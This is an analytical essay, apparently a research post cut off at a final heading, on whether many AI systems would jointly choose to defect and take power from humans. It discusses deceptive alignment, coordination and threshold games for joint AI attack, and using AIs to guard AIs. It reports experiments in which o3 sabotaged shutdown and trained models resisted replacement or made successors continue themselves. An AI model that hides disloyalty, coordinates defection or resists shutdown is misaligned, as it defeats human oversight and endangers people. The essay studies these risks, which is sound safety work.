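# Whether many separately built AI systems face a collective choice to defect

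## The argument that treats all AI systems as one agent facing a test

Developers train advanced artificial intelligence systems on large amounts of data and feedback instead of writing their behaviour line by line. Nobody can yet tell with much confidence what goals a trained system has by examining its inner workings. AI alignment research tries to make such systems do what the people they serve intend, including when nobody is watching. The field's more pessimistic researchers expect that some future system will emerge from training with goals of its own, see that humans stand in the way of them, and take power from humans.

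Defection here means an AI system's choice to act against the people it is meant to serve in order to gain or keep power. For example, a system defects if it deceives its overseers to stop them from changing its goals, intending to act on those goals later. A coding assistant that accidentally wipes a customer's database has not defected, however bad the damage.

Much of the pessimists' case rests on the difficulty of telling loyal AI systems from disloyal ones by their behavior. A disloyal system that understands its position has good reason to act like a loyal one for as long as defection would fail, since its developers would retrain it or switch it off after a failed attempt. Suppose an observer starts at odds of nine to one that a system is loyal. If nine out of ten disloyal systems would have given themselves away by now, a clean record raises the odds to ninety to one. If every disloyal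 system would have hidden successfully, the odds stay at nine to one however long the clean record is.

Critics often answer that AI will arrive gradually, in many systems from many companies, with no single decisive moment. Pessimists reply that the systems together will still one day be able to win against humans. Whether that reply works depends on who, if anyone, makes the choice to defect.

### Before and After

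Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave the problem its best-known form in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its online supplement, *A Closer Look at Before and After*, divides the development of AI into the time Before a system could kill everyone, or resist attempts to correct it, and the time After. Engineers must do all their safe testing Before, but the alignment has to hold After. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to making a co-worker, Bob, the dictator of a country based on a trial as mock dictator of a town. During the trial the townspeople can still beat Bob up and deny him the job, so his good conduct is weak evidence of what he would do with an army.

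Yudkowsky and Soares consider two ways around the problem: reading the system's mind to predict what it would think if it saw a real opportunity, and building a simulation good enough to fool it. They argue that both methods depend on a theory of how the mind works, and that nobody can test this theory under the conditions that matter until the opportunity is real. The mind may also change a lot before then, especially if the AI designs its own successors.

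There are two arguments to separate, because having many systems affects them differently. The engineering argument is that nobody learns from a failure that kills all the observers, so whatever has to work After has to work on the first try. The argument from motive is that a disloyal system loses its reasons to behave well as soon as it could win.

The engineering argument alone is fairly weak evidence of danger. In the discussion under Boaz Barak's *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, one commenter grants that conditions will differ but points out that a machine built in America usually works in Australia. Another replies that an AI able to take over has an incentive to defect that it mostly lacked before. This reply is reasonable, but it relies entirely on the argument from motive, which does not apply to ordinary machines because they do not behave well in one place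 in order to be sent to another.

### The gradualist answer

In *More Was Possible*, a review published in the magazine Asterisk in September 2025, Clara Collier objects that the book's argument depends on picturing the danger as one superintelligent AI that no other system can monitor or counter. Collier says most people in the field expect something else. Even *AI 2027*, a scenario Collier calls relatively extreme, has several competing AIs that become more capable and more power-seeking over years, which gives humans plenty of chances to catch them. Collier argues that if progress is continuous, even if it is fast, "we'll have more than one shot at the goal."

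Barak, who works on alignment at OpenAI, reaches a similar view by considering how the Bob scenario would work in practice. There would be many Bobs, and they would start as interns, then manage other Bobs, and perhaps govern a town and then a province before anyone put them in charge of a country. For the pessimists' story to come true, every Bob would have to hide its intentions perfectly while still failing at plenty of other tasks. Barak finds this very unlikely, though he does not think success is assured. If humanity fails, he expects that it will have "had many shots and missed them all." He adds that with many copies of a system running, and several companies releasing systems of similar ability, some escape attempts would probably be discovered even if each system had calculated its chances correctly.

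Having many systems could make disloyalty much harder to hide. Suppose each disloyal system has a 90 percent chance of staying hidden throughout the period in which defection would fail. If twenty such systems hide or slip up independently, the chance that all of them stay hidden is 0.9 to the twentieth power, or about 12 percent. If they all succeed or fail together, the chance remains 90 percent. Barak's optimism therefore depends on the systems being independent in this way, which having twenty of them does not establish.

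Yudkowsky told Collier, in response to an earlier version of the review, that his arguments do not require a sudden jump in ability. He seems to be right on this narrow point. Defenders of the book add that catching a weaker system gives useful practice on a related, easier problem, but not a second attempt at the hard one. A commenter under Barak's essay gives an example. An AI's estimate of its chance of taking over rises by one percentage point a day, and it will act once the estimate reaches a threshold that its developers do not know. Everything looks fine until, say, day 23, when it tries to take over. Its behaviour changes overnight even though its ability has grown smoothly. The developers might do better by tricking the AI into overestimating its chances by five points, so that it acts on day 18. They would then be running an 18 percent risk of a takeover, and would still have to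 work out how to make the next version hold back when its chance reaches 23 percent.

But the worked case involves one system with one estimate and one threshold. If twenty systems had different thresholds, information and goals, the most impatient one would probably act early and fail visibly. Collier's answer combines two claims, that change will be gradual and that there will be many systems, and the worked case addresses only the first.

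Gradual change might also help in a way unrelated to testing. The review *I enjoyed most of IABIED* accepts something like the book's thesis for a superintelligence built with current techniques in a world like the present one, but doubts that superintelligence will arrive in such a world. Years of weaker AI could produce better defences and better tools for alignment research. A pessimist can accept this and still ask whether anyone will have tested those defences against systems that could actually win.

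### From "they could" to "they will decide"

Pessimists reply to gradualists that many AI systems together will at some point be able to overpower humanity, so they, like a single AI, will face a first, untested choice. Yudkowsky and Soares explicitly include groups of AIs, writing of "a superintelligence or set of superintelligences." They contrast an "AI, or system of AIs" that sees no realistic option of killing everyone with a later one that "does see that option."

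Holden Karnofsky had made the same argument earlier on his blog, Cold Takes. In *High-level hopes for AI alignment*, he calls it the King Lear problem, after the king who must judge how his daughters will treat him once they hold power. He writes that AI systems might become capable and widespread enough to have opportunities to take control of the world, and that it is hard to know "whether they'll take these opportunities." *AI could defeat all of us combined* argues that AIs with roughly human abilities could be enough to pose this danger, even without superintelligence. If no single system is much cleverer than a person, a takeover would require a great many systems acting toward the same end.

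Barak agrees that once AI systems run deep in the world's infrastructure, a sudden and simultaneous turn to malice by all of them would succeed, quite possibly to the point of human extinction. But he doubts that it makes sense to think of the various models as "a singular entity." The two sides can therefore agree about what the systems could do together and still disagree about whether to treat them as one agent.

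A bank's depositors could ruin it this afternoon by all asking for their money back, in the sense that some combination of their individual actions would bring the bank down. It doesn't follow that they are deciding this afternoon whether to ruin it. A decision also requires someone, or some group able to act as one, for whom that combination is an option.

Suppose there are n AI systems, and system i takes action aᵢ. The claim about ability is that at least one combination of actions (a₁, …, aₙ) would cause humans to lose control. The claim about choice is that some agent selects between that combination and a peaceful one. When n is 1, the two claims nearly coincide, because a system that has a winning action and knows it has the choice. When n is larger, each system controls only its own action. All n systems may know that a joint attack would succeed, even though any one of them would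 be caught if it attacked alone. The phrase "system of AIs" that "does see that option" obscures the difference between knowing that the group has an option and having that option individually.

The argument from motive assumes an agent that behaves well while defection would fail and defects once it would succeed. If many systems could win together but any one defecting alone would still fail, no system has a new reason to defect unless it expects others to do so too. Without that expectation, the argument gives no reason to think that the systems' past good behaviour was a pretence. The engineering argument still holds, because a catastrophe caused by many systems would be as final as one caused by a single system, and people would have had no chance to practise on it.

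Some pessimists explicitly assume that AI systems would cooperate. One commenter asks Barak to suppose that all scheming AIs are perfectly allied, so that an early model is indifferent between taking over itself and leaving the job to a successor, even one from another company. Above some level of ability X, schemers can reliably lie in wait undetected. At level Y, far above X, the AIs can collectively take over. Researchers can then catch and study only the schemers below X, which may be unlike the more capable ones because they get caught, and must hope that their methods still work up to Y. If the AIs are allied, this is a good argument, and the gradualists have no easy answer to it. The commenter describes the case as relatively pessimistic but not totally implausible. Whether AI systems from different developers would collude is a separate question.

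The word "first" is also harder to apply when there are many systems. Another participant in the same discussion describes a repeated game that humanity can lose only once. Developers align one superintelligence this year, a smarter one next year, and a third the year after, and every success has to hold. That is a serious worry, but it describes a series of tests with time to improve between them. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) goes further and takes seriously the possibility of a fairly stable balance among many AIs that continue to compete and cooperate well after they outclass humans. In such a world, the systems could for years be jointly able to overthrow humanity without there being a particular day on which they had to decide whether to do so.

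### A game with one player on the AI side

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) treats all AI systems as one agent in a game-theoretic model with explicit assumptions. The model has two players, "humans" and "AIs," who are in conflict. It assumes that the AIs have roughly human ability, reason strategically, and have goals somewhat at odds with those of their owners. Each player can attack, which means trying to disempower the other permanently, or ignore the other and pursue its own aims. Human attacks include switching an AI off or retraining it. The table gives the humans' payoff first.

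| | AIs attack | AIs ignore |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| Humans ignore | 0 / 5,000 | 3,000 / 3,000 |

If the humans attack, the AIs get 1,000 by fighting back and nothing otherwise. If the humans ignore them, the AIs get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by keeping the peace. Attacking is better for the AIs either way, and the same is true for the humans. Both sides therefore attack and get a total of 2,000, instead of the 6,000 they would have gotten from peace. These payoffs make the game a prisoner's dilemma. Only their order matters, and Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that a different order would produce a different game.

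Reducing each side to one player is standard in models of war, which treat a whole state as a single actor. This simplification helps show how two parties could fight even though both would prefer peace and neither is malicious. It also makes remedies easier to compare. Salib and Goldstein find that a legal right not to be switched off would do little to prevent conflict, while rights to hold property, make contracts and sue could make continued trade worth more to both sides than victory.

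The model cannot show whether the AIs would act together, because it assumes that they do. The result changes if the AI player is split into two systems with different goals and an attack succeeds only if both join. As long as the humans stay peaceful, each system gets 1,500 if neither attacks and 2,500 if both do. A system that attacks alone gets nothing, while the other still gets 1,500. A system now does better by attacking only if it thinks the other is more than 60 percent likely to join, since 2,500 × 0.6 is 1,500. Peace is now an equilibrium, and so is joint attack. Which one occurs depends on what each system expects the other to do, which the original table cannot represent.

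Human behaviour can still give the two systems the same incentive, though. If humans attack both, each system gets a payoff of zero unless both resist, in which case each gets 500. Neither can do worse by resisting, and each might do better, so both have the same reason to resist even without an agreement. The one-player model is most accurate where humans threaten AI systems as a class.

Salib and Goldstein acknowledge the assumption. They leave open the question of how to count AI systems, and in a footnote suggest that treating AIs as one actor "may not be a simplification at all." They reason that the first artificial general intelligence, meaning a system at least as capable as humans at most valuable work, might exist in millions of copies with identical goals and the ability to coordinate, and might also crowd out investment in rivals. This view is easiest to defend for copies of one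 model, and much harder to extend to a world like the one Barak describes, in which several companies release models of similar strength in quick succession. Salib and Goldstein also give a counterexample, in which two hostile groups of humans each align an AI to their own narrow interests and the two AIs are then in conflict.

### Four diagnoses

Banks can fail in several ways, and the same distinctions apply to defection by AI systems. One customer who owns nearly all the deposits may withdraw them. Several large customers may agree to withdraw their money on the same morning. Thousands of strangers may read the same alarming report and each decide independently to withdraw. Or customers may gradually move to competitors with better rates over ten years, until the bank closes even though nobody wanted to harm it.

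For AI systems, the single owner corresponds to a collective agent, a group whose joint behaviour is well explained and predicted by ascribing beliefs, goals and decisions to the group itself. The pessimist's reply then works almost unchanged, because the group makes a choice and that choice is untested. The customers who agree to leave together correspond to a coalition, in which separate agents keep their own goals but act together by agreement, signal or shared expectation. In this case the pessimist must also explain how the agents would come to trust one another without humans noticing. The frightened strangers correspond to systems making correlated choices, which tend to match because of shared causes or shared reasoning. The slow drift corresponds to a structural failure, a bad outcome that incentives and interactions among many actors produce without anyone deciding on it. Such a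 failure could be just as bad for humanity, but it could happen without any AI hiding anything.

The order in which to check these possibilities matters. The first step is to establish what the systems could do together and what any one of them could do by its own choice. Decisive strategic advantage, the ability to disempower all humans if one tries, takes four different forms here. If a single system could disempower all humans alone, the original argument applies to that system and the others don't matter. If none could, the next question is whether the systems make up one agent, because if they do, the pessimist's reply is nearly intact. The next things to look for are a coalition and then shared causes that would lead the systems to make the same choice separately. Structural failure comes last because almost any large disaster will involve bad incentives somewhere, and it is too easy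 to stop there without checking whether some of the systems were acting on a plan.

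## What the systems could do together and what any of them can choose

Pessimists who expect many AI systems to be able to overpower humanity can have different situations in mind. In 2024 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sorted these situations into four kinds of decisive strategic advantage. For each kind, he asked what would have to happen for it to end in disaster and whether humans could avoid giving AI systems that advantage.

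| Kind | What it means | What disaster requires | How humans could avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | One system could take over without help from any other | That system tries | Keep the rest of the world strong enough to stop any single system |
| Coordination | Several systems could take over together, and they are able to coordinate the attempt | They all try, and they coordinate | Rely less on AI systems to restrain each other, and keep them from coordinating |
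| Short-term correlation | Humans would lose control if several systems each sought power within a short period, even without coordinating | Each system makes that choice within the short period | Hardest of the four to avoid, because cutting communication between systems is not enough |
| Long-term correlation | The same, over a longer period | Each system makes that choice within the longer period | Notice and correct each attempt before others add to it |

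Most stories about AI takeover involve the unilateral kind, and Carlsmith thinks humans should try never to let it arise. They might succeed if power stays spread out and defences keep improving. They might fail if one system starts far ahead, or gains on everyone else quickly by copying and improving itself. (Carlsmith counts copies as one agent if they share a training history and work toward the same outcome, so a million such copies could still have a unilateral advantage.)

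The two kinds of correlation differ only in timing. Suppose a system escapes from a lab and spreads across servers in one country, and later another system does the same elsewhere with no information about the first. If six months pass between the escapes, humans may have regained full control before the second one begins. If only a few days pass, they may not. The outcome depends on the recovery window, the time in which humans can still notice and reverse one system's attempt to take power before others add to it.

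Only the coordination kind gives several systems an option they could take together. The correlation kinds describe what would happen if separate choices all went the same way, and Carlsmith admits that "strategic advantage" is a stretch here, since there need not be anyone carrying out a strategy. In an extreme case, humans might lose control only if every AI system turned on them at exactly the same moment. The systems would then have joint capacity, meaning some combination of their actions would succeed, but without coordination the chance of that coincidence is tiny.

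### Using AI systems to guard AI systems

Carlsmith's argument for expecting AI systems to be jointly able to take over starts from a world that gradualists would welcome. In that world no single system can take over, probably because other AI systems would stop it. For example, a company might use a superintelligent defender to protect its network from a superintelligent hacker, or have one AI system review the work of another whose behaviour people can no longer follow. A country threatened by an AI-run army might build its own. If at some point only systems B, C and D keep system A from taking over, then the four together have enough power to take over, because nothing else could have stopped A.

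This is a good argument for joint capacity. It requires no assumption about what B, C and D want, and they would not have to attack anyone, since A wins if they do nothing to stop it. How many of them would have to fail as guards depends on how humans have arranged them. Suppose each guard fails 10 percent of the time, independently. If any one guard can stop A, then A gets through only when all three fail, which happens 0.1 percent of the time. If stopping A takes all three, a single failure is enough, and A gets through about 27 percent of the time.

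Humans may not have to depend so heavily on AI agents. Carlsmith mentions AI tools that are not agents, technology whose properties people can verify for themselves, and fields where defence is much easier than attack. He still thinks heavy reliance is likely overall, and more likely than a single system ever gaining a unilateral advantage.

Carlsmith also points out that the argument doesn't show that A, B, C and D can coordinate. They might need communication channels that humans don't monitor, and they might not have any. He thinks that preventing coordination could be an important line of defence against systems only somewhat more capable than people, but doubts that it would hold against highly superintelligent systems working in settings that humans can't understand. If AI development continues unabated, he expects some set of systems to gain a coordination advantage eventually.

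Trusting AI systems on the grounds that they cannot coordinate is risky, because it relies on an untested assumption about their abilities instead of one about their motives. The assumption about abilities is probably easier to test, since developers can instruct systems to coordinate under supervision and see how far they get. But a disloyal system might fail such a test on purpose.

### Could the German army have overthrown Hitler?

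Large groups of people already have joint capacity of this sort; almost any army has enough weapons to overthrow its own government. Lawford-Smith (2012), in *The Feasibility of Collectives' Actions*, asks whether the German army was able to overthrow Hitler, and concludes that it probably wasn't. The army had the weapons, the training and physical access to him. But informers were everywhere, treason was punishable by death, and a soldier who started planning a coup would soon have confided in the wrong person. On her view, a group's abilities are made up of its members' abilities, so if the soldiers couldn't do their parts, the army couldn't stage the coup. A soldier could still have tried something very reckless, but she counts him as unable for all practical purposes.

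That seems slightly too strong. Some officers did find each other, and in July 1944 one of them set off a bomb at Hitler's headquarters. The coup failed and the regime executed many of the people involved. It would be more accurate to say that looking for allies was so dangerous that almost no one tried. The same goes for AI systems under surveillance. It is more useful to ask how much risk a system runs by approaching another than whether it can.

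Collins's *Abilities and Obligations* uses "ability" much more broadly. On her account, an unorganised group is able to bring about an outcome if every member can do a part in some pattern of behaviour that would robustly produce it. A mob is able to storm the Capitol, and people who buy and sell milk are able to standardise its price, though most of them never think about the market as a whole. Humanity is even able to have everyone who can touch their nose do so at 4 p.m. next Tuesday. Flukes don't count, because the pattern has to produce the outcome robustly. Fifty philosophers at a conference are not able to all hit the bull's-eye at darts tonight, even if each might. By this standard, the German army probably was able to overthrow Hitler.

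Ability in this generous sense is close to joint capacity, and Collins argues that groups can have it without being able to make decisions. If every person on Earth decided to halt climate change, there would be billions of decisions with the same content, each controlled by the person who made it. Conditional plans don't produce a group decision either. A driver who decides to turn left if the car in front does has not made a group decision with the other driver. So even if every AI system wanted humans out of the way, there might be nothing that decided for them all. Her argument concerns large groups whose members aren't committed to forming consistent beliefs and preferences as a group. AI systems that had this commitment might be a collective agent.

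Collins also discusses a stricter account by the philosopher Felix Pinkert. In his basic case, agents are jointly able to do something only if exactly one pattern of actions stands out as the way to do it and each agent believes its part is necessary. She rejects this because it would imply that milk buyers have no ability to affect the market. Her objection is fair for milk buyers, but a deliberate attack on humanity by separate AI systems would be much closer to what Pinkert describes, because each system would need to know which plan the others were following.

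### Strangers who fail to act

Some philosophers hold unorganised groups responsible for what they fail to do. The best-known argument is in Virginia Held's *Can a Random Collection of Individuals be Morally Responsible?* (1970). Her central example is a few strangers in a subway car who watch one person beat up another and do nothing. If they are to blame as a group, then presumably they could have chosen to do something as a group, even though they had never met. Pessimists could say the same about AI systems from different companies.

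Held's argument depends on the right action being obvious to any reasonable person. CounterPunch's *Collective Responsibility and Our Moral Compass* (2021) applies it to train passengers who did not help a woman under attack. She obviously needed help, the passengers could have helped alone or together without obvious danger, and nobody in the group would have objected. These conditions make it very easy for strangers to act together. But AI systems considering an attack on humans would be in great danger if the attack failed, and they couldn't assume that the other systems would approve.

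Schmid (2016), in *Collective Responsibilities of Random Collections*, makes the subway case harder by supposing that the attacker is stronger than any one passenger but two could stop him. One passenger calls for help and gets no response. The group has failed to act, but this passenger has done nothing wrong. Schmid takes this as an objection to Held, who thought that if a group is responsible for a failure, every member must share the responsibility. He still thinks the group can be responsible, provided the passengers are jointly aware of what is happening and share a moral outlook.

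Stanley Bates objects, as Petersson (2007) reports in *Collective Omissions and Responsibility*, that Held's groups aren't really random. In all her examples, people already have at least an informal way of making decisions, and they discuss what they might do. Petersson gives a case with no such discussion. Someone is trapped under a girder that any two people could lift, nobody lifts it, and the victim dies. If a hundred people were within reach, 4,950 different pairs could have saved the victim, and it would be absurd to say that every pair had decided not to. Petersson would blame only those groups that could have helped and knowingly and wilfully did not.

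AI agents that exchange messages while working on a shared project are in some ways like Held's passengers. Systems that rival companies run on separate networks are more like the pairs who could have lifted the girder. Held suggests that strangers may at least be responsible for not organising themselves, but Lawford-Smith points out that nobody can form a group alone. Each person has reason to try only if the others are likely to join, and the same is true of any earlier step to get them to join. The regress ends only when someone believes the others will do their share.

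### Why a working plan isn't enough

Computer scientists have put this distinction into mathematical form. Let σ = (σ₁, …, σₙ) be a list of strategies, one for each of n agents. Joint capacity requires only that some list works:

∃σ: σ achieves the goal.

In 2007 Ghaderi, Levesque and Lespérance, in *A Logical Theory of Coordination and Joint Ability*, set out a stronger condition for joint ability. Each agent begins with every strategy open to it. It discards any strategy that looks worse than another, given its beliefs and the strategies that it thinks the others have kept. The agents repeat this until they have nothing more to discard. They are jointly able to achieve the goal if every combination of the remaining strategies works:

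∀σ: if each σᵢ is among agent i's remaining strategies, then σ achieves the goal.

One of their examples can be retold as a story about a burglar and a lookout. The burglar has to go in only if the guard has left the building, which the lookout can see but the burglar can't. The lookout can whistle or stay silent. A whistle could mean "go in" and silence "stay out," or the reverse, and either code would work. But if the two haven't agreed on a code beforehand, the burglar can't work out what a whistle means, so they have no joint ability even though two plans would succeed.

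Now suppose the job also requires the lookout to whistle if the guard has left and to stay silent otherwise, perhaps because a driver round the corner is listening. The task is more demanding, but the whistle now has only one possible meaning, so the burglar can rely on it. Ghaderi and colleagues prove that, more generally, a team may be able to achieve a demanding goal but not an easier one. So if human defences had many weak points, AI systems that couldn't communicate might find it harder to settle on the same plan of attack. This wouldn't be very reassuring if the extra weak points also meant that fewer systems were needed for an attack to succeed.

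The pessimist's reply depends on joint ability, but the usual evidence, including Carlsmith's argument about guards, establishes only joint capacity. Even joint ability in this sense leaves out the risk of failure. The agents in this framework all want to achieve the goal and lose nothing if they fail, whereas an AI system that joins a failed rebellion could lose everything it cares about.

### A threshold game

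Suppose there are twenty AI systems, and an attack on humanity succeeds if at least fifteen join it. Each system decides separately whether to join. Joining pays 10 if the attack succeeds and costs 30 if it fails, because humans then retrain the system or shut it down. Abstaining pays 0 either way. If a system thinks that an attack it joins has probability p of succeeding, it should join when

10p − 30(1 − p) > 0,

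which means when p is greater than 75 percent.

Like the two-system version of Salib and Goldstein's game, the twenty-system version has two equilibria, in which no system can do better by changing only its own action. Either all twenty join and get 10 each, or all twenty abstain and get 0, but no system ever chooses between these two outcomes.

A system joins only if it is quite confident that enough of the others will. Suppose it thinks each of the nineteen others is 70 percent likely to join, independently. The chance that at least fourteen join is then only 47 percent, so the system stays out. If it thinks each is 80 percent likely to join, the chance is 84 percent and it joins. A fairly small change in what the systems expect of one another can therefore lead them to attack, even though none of them has become stronger or changed its goals.

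A long peace among AI systems would not prove that they are loyal. All twenty might welcome a takeover and abstain only because each expects the others to abstain. Pessimists are right that such a peace could end abruptly.

The 75 percent threshold depends on the payoffs. The figures below ignore the small chance that one system's choice decides the result. If systems that stayed out each lost 20 when a rebellion succeeded, a system should join when it thinks success is more than 50 percent likely. If abstainers instead shared in the victory and got 5, the threshold would be about 86 percent. If they got 5 whatever happened, it would be 87.5 percent. The property and contract rights that Salib and Goldstein propose for AI systems could provide such a guaranteed benefit.

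### Would capable systems find the better equilibrium?

A pessimist can object that systems this capable would manage to coordinate. All twenty prefer 10 to 0, and each can work out that the others do too. A roomful of students could solve the problem in one conversation, so it would be strange if superintelligent systems could not.

This is a strong objection, but it assumes that the students can talk to each other. Several standard logics of group power make a similar assumption. In these logics, a coalition has the power to achieve something whenever a winning joint strategy exists, which Ghaderi and colleagues say is justified only if its members can communicate freely enough to agree on a plan. *The Logic of Joint Ability in Two-Player Tacit Games* likewise finds that two of the most influential logics, Coalition Logic and Alternating-time Temporal Logic, apparently assume perfectly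 reliable communication. They leave out the difficulty that the economist Thomas Schelling made famous, in which two people have to meet in a city without having agreed where. Clever people often manage this by picking an obvious place, and AI systems might do it better, but it is much less clear whether they could also find an obvious time and method for overthrowing humanity.

AI systems that can exchange messages still need to trust those messages to coordinate a rebellion. Human testers could send fake invitations to rebel. If a system thinks that more than one invitation in four is a trap, it must put an attack's chance of success below 75 percent, so it should refuse even if it is sure that every genuine conspirator would join. Informers similarly made German soldiers wary of joining conspiracies.

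The objection also assumes that victory would be good for every system that joined. Systems with different goals might turn on each other afterwards. Suppose a system thinks there is a one in five chance that its allies would discard it after winning, a loss of 30. The expected value of victory then falls from 10 to 2, and the system should join only if it thinks success is more than about 94 percent likely. If the chance of betrayal is one in four, the expected value of victory is zero, and the system has no reason to join even if success is certain.

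Finally, agents who reason well don't always end up at the equilibrium that is best for them. Economists have studied similar games in which each player has slightly different private information about how many must join for an attack to succeed. In a standard version, only one equilibrium remains. A player undecided between joining and abstaining acts as though every possible number of other joiners were equally likely. With twenty systems and the original payoffs, the systems therefore join only when five or fewer would be enough to win. When success takes fifteen, they all abstain, even though they would all do better by attacking together.

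This result doesn't guarantee peace. It applies to players who choose once and at the same time, and models in which players can attack repeatedly may have several equilibria again. It also depends heavily on what the systems stand to gain and lose. If victory were worth 30 and failure meant losing only 10, the same reasoning would lead all twenty systems to attack whenever fifteen or fewer attackers were enough to win.

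## Deciding what counts as one agent

If the twenty AI systems in the threshold game were one agent, it would choose the attack without having to guess what anyone else would do. So judging the pessimist's reply requires knowing how many agents there are, which is surprisingly hard to determine for AI systems.

### Counting 60,000 copies

Imagine that three developers, Alder, Birch and Cedar, each have two AI models. Each model has its own weights, the numbers set in training that determine how it responds. Many computers can run the same weights at once, and here each model runs as 10,000 copies. Suppose also, unrealistically, that everybody knows what the copies want.

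| Model | Origin | What its copies want |
|---|---|---|
| Alder-1 | Alder's first training run | As many theorems proved as possible, by anyone |
| Alder-2 | Alder-1 trained it to share its goal | The same |
| Birch-1 | Birch's first training run, with no link to Alder | The same, by coincidence |
| Birch-2 | Birch's second training run | Each copy wants to keep itself running |
| Cedar-1 | Cedar's first training run | As much forest as possible |
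| Cedar-2 | An update of Cedar-1 that changed its goal | As much farmland as possible |

Counting running instances gives 60,000 agents, counting sets of weights gives six, and counting developers gives three. Each count is useful. An engineer stopping a misbehaving process needs to know which instance it is, and a regulator may mostly care which company to call. But none of these counts reflects the systems' goals. Cedar's two models come from one company but are trying to get the same land for different purposes, and Alder's two models have exactly the same goal despite having different weights.

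Counting by the outcome the copies want gives 10,003 agents. All the copies of Alder-1, Alder-2 and Birch-1 count as one, Cedar's models add two more, and every copy of Birch-2 counts separately because each wants to survive itself. Philosophers call a goal like Birch-2's indexical, meaning that it depends on who achieves it. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, give the example of a climber who wants to reach the top of Kilimanjaro and isn't satisfied when a friend gets there.

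Carlsmith's rule requires a shared training history, or lineage, as well as a shared goal. The goal must be impartial, meaning the outcome matters to the instances no matter who brings it about. A lineage includes copies of the same weights, updates that preserve the goal, and new agents that old agents train to share it. It excludes systems from different developers that happen to have the same goal. Birch-1 therefore counts as a separate agent, and the total rises to 10,004.

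One extra agent in ten thousand can determine whether a takeover requires separate agents to cooperate. Suppose that any 25,000 copies acting together could take over. If everything that wants theorems is one agent, that agent has 30,000 copies and can take over alone, so the original argument about a single AI applies in full. On Carlsmith's rule, Alder's agent has 20,000 copies and Birch-1's has 10,000, so neither can take over without cooperating with other agents. The total number of agents can be quite misleading here, because most of them are Birch-2's copies, which have very little power each.

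Carlsmith presents his rule as a rough one, but it seems better than counting by goals alone for judging the pessimist's reply. Alder's and Birch's models may not know that they share a goal, and even if they do, each still has to work out how the other plans to pursue it. Shared lineage doesn't guarantee this knowledge either. Ten thousand copies of Alder-1 that cannot communicate have to act separately, even if they have good reason to expect one another to think alike.

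### Twins, swarms and characters

Arbel, Salib and Goldstein ask which AI should face legal consequences when one causes harm. (Salib and Goldstein are the researchers who treated all AIs as one player in their game between humans and AIs.) The three imagine identical twins, Anna and Betty. Anna gets the blame whenever either twin does something wrong. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna will not deter Betty. But if each twin is happy as long as either of them gets what she wants, Anna will gladly confess to everything while Betty carries on. To deter bad behaviour, the law has to treat the indifferent twins as two agents and the devoted twins as one.

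The principle of psychological individuation is to count agents by looking for coherent bundles of beliefs and desires. The idea goes back to John Locke. On his approach, mental states belong to one thinker if they interact in the way typical of a single mind. For example, a belief that it is raining and a desire to stay dry lead someone to take an umbrella only if the same person has both.

For the invented population, this principle gives no fixed number of agents. If no copy can pass anything to another, one copy's beliefs never combine with another's desires, and a strict reading gives 60,000 agents. If Alder's 20,000 copies all read and write a shared memory, they start to look like one agent. The devoted twins complicate this, because they count as one agent based on what they want, even though neither can read the other's mind. Shared concerns may be enough to make punishing one twin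 pointless, but a coordinated attack also requires each copy to have a good idea of what the others will do.

*Where is the Mind?* (2026) raises a similar difficulty with counting minds by persona, the character that a language model adopts in a conversation. It describes a captive named Chanda whose captors run several instances of him at once to get more code written. It seems natural to recognise them all as Chanda, but instances of an AI persona in separate conversations carry over no memories or intentions, and they can hold contradictory beliefs at the same time. If one instance thinks the time to attack is today and another thinks it is next month, having the same character won't make them act together.

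Real deployments are likely to be messier. Arbel and colleagues open with a story set in 2030 about a householder who lets an AI agent speed up a slow internet connection. The agent makes seventeen copies of itself, consults models from other companies and sends out cheap open-source agents to probe the router. Three months later the FBI arrives, because the network has been piggybacking on a defence contractor's. By then some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody can say which one approved the connection. Even with complete logs, an investigator would have to decide whether a swarm is one agent, whether systems from several companies can form one, and how much of an agent's weights and instructions can change before it becomes a different agent. Copies make this harder, since they may inherit all of an agent's history or only part. Investigators also mostly have to infer goals from behaviour,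 and different goals can produce behaviour that looks the same.

### Do AI systems treat their copies as themselves?

There is some evidence on whether AI models care about their copies as they do about themselves, but it is mixed. Arbel and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. When the researchers told models that the computer held their only copy and that they would never run again, those that had already resisted shutdown did so more often. Arbel and colleagues think this suggests that at least some models do care about their copies in this way. But the words "you will never run again" may simply have drawn the models' attention to self-preservation.

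Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, tried to change what models count as themselves. They trained versions of each of five open-weight models to say that "I" refers to its weights, its running instance, its model family, its goal or its preferences. For each answer, they used 1,200 short dialogues about what the model was and when it would cease to exist. None expressed wishes or plans. They then told each model about an identical deployment running elsewhere and asked whether it counted that deployment as itself. They also asked whether it would accept being shut down and having its weights deleted if another deployment took over its work.

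| What the model learned to identify with | Says the identical deployment is itself | Accepts an identical replacement | Accepts an unrelated replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no extra training) | under 1% | 47% | 58% |
| Weights | 70% | 74% | 18% |
| Model family | 39% | 74% | 28% |
| Goal | 80% | 95% | 52% |
| Preferences | 83% | 84% | 13% |
| Running instance | 0% | 11% | 5% |

Without extra training, the models almost never referred to an identical deployment as themselves, and they were slightly less willing to make way for it than for a stranger. So we can't assume that 10,000 copies of a model will see themselves as one agent. But training on a fairly small amount of text drastically changed the models' responses. The number of agents in Alder's data centre might therefore change without the systems becoming any more capable, and perhaps without Alder intending it.

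The training also affected how models treated their successors. Hao and Ho asked each model to set up a more capable system that would replace it. In 96 percent of responses, untrained models chose a successor that would follow the human operator. Models trained to identify with their family, goal or preferences made the successor a continuation of themselves in 48, 44 and 43 percent of responses, respectively. A lineage in Carlsmith's sense could extend itself this way.

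The results come from multiple-choice questions about hypothetical situations, and Hao and Ho trained each version only once. The replacement was always either identical or completely unrelated, so the results don't show how a model would treat another company's system with the same goal. Still, the results matter for the gradualists' hope that the most impatient system will rebel early and get caught. A copy that regards the other copies as itself has less reason to be impatient, because it loses nothing by leaving the attack to them.

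### When a group can decide

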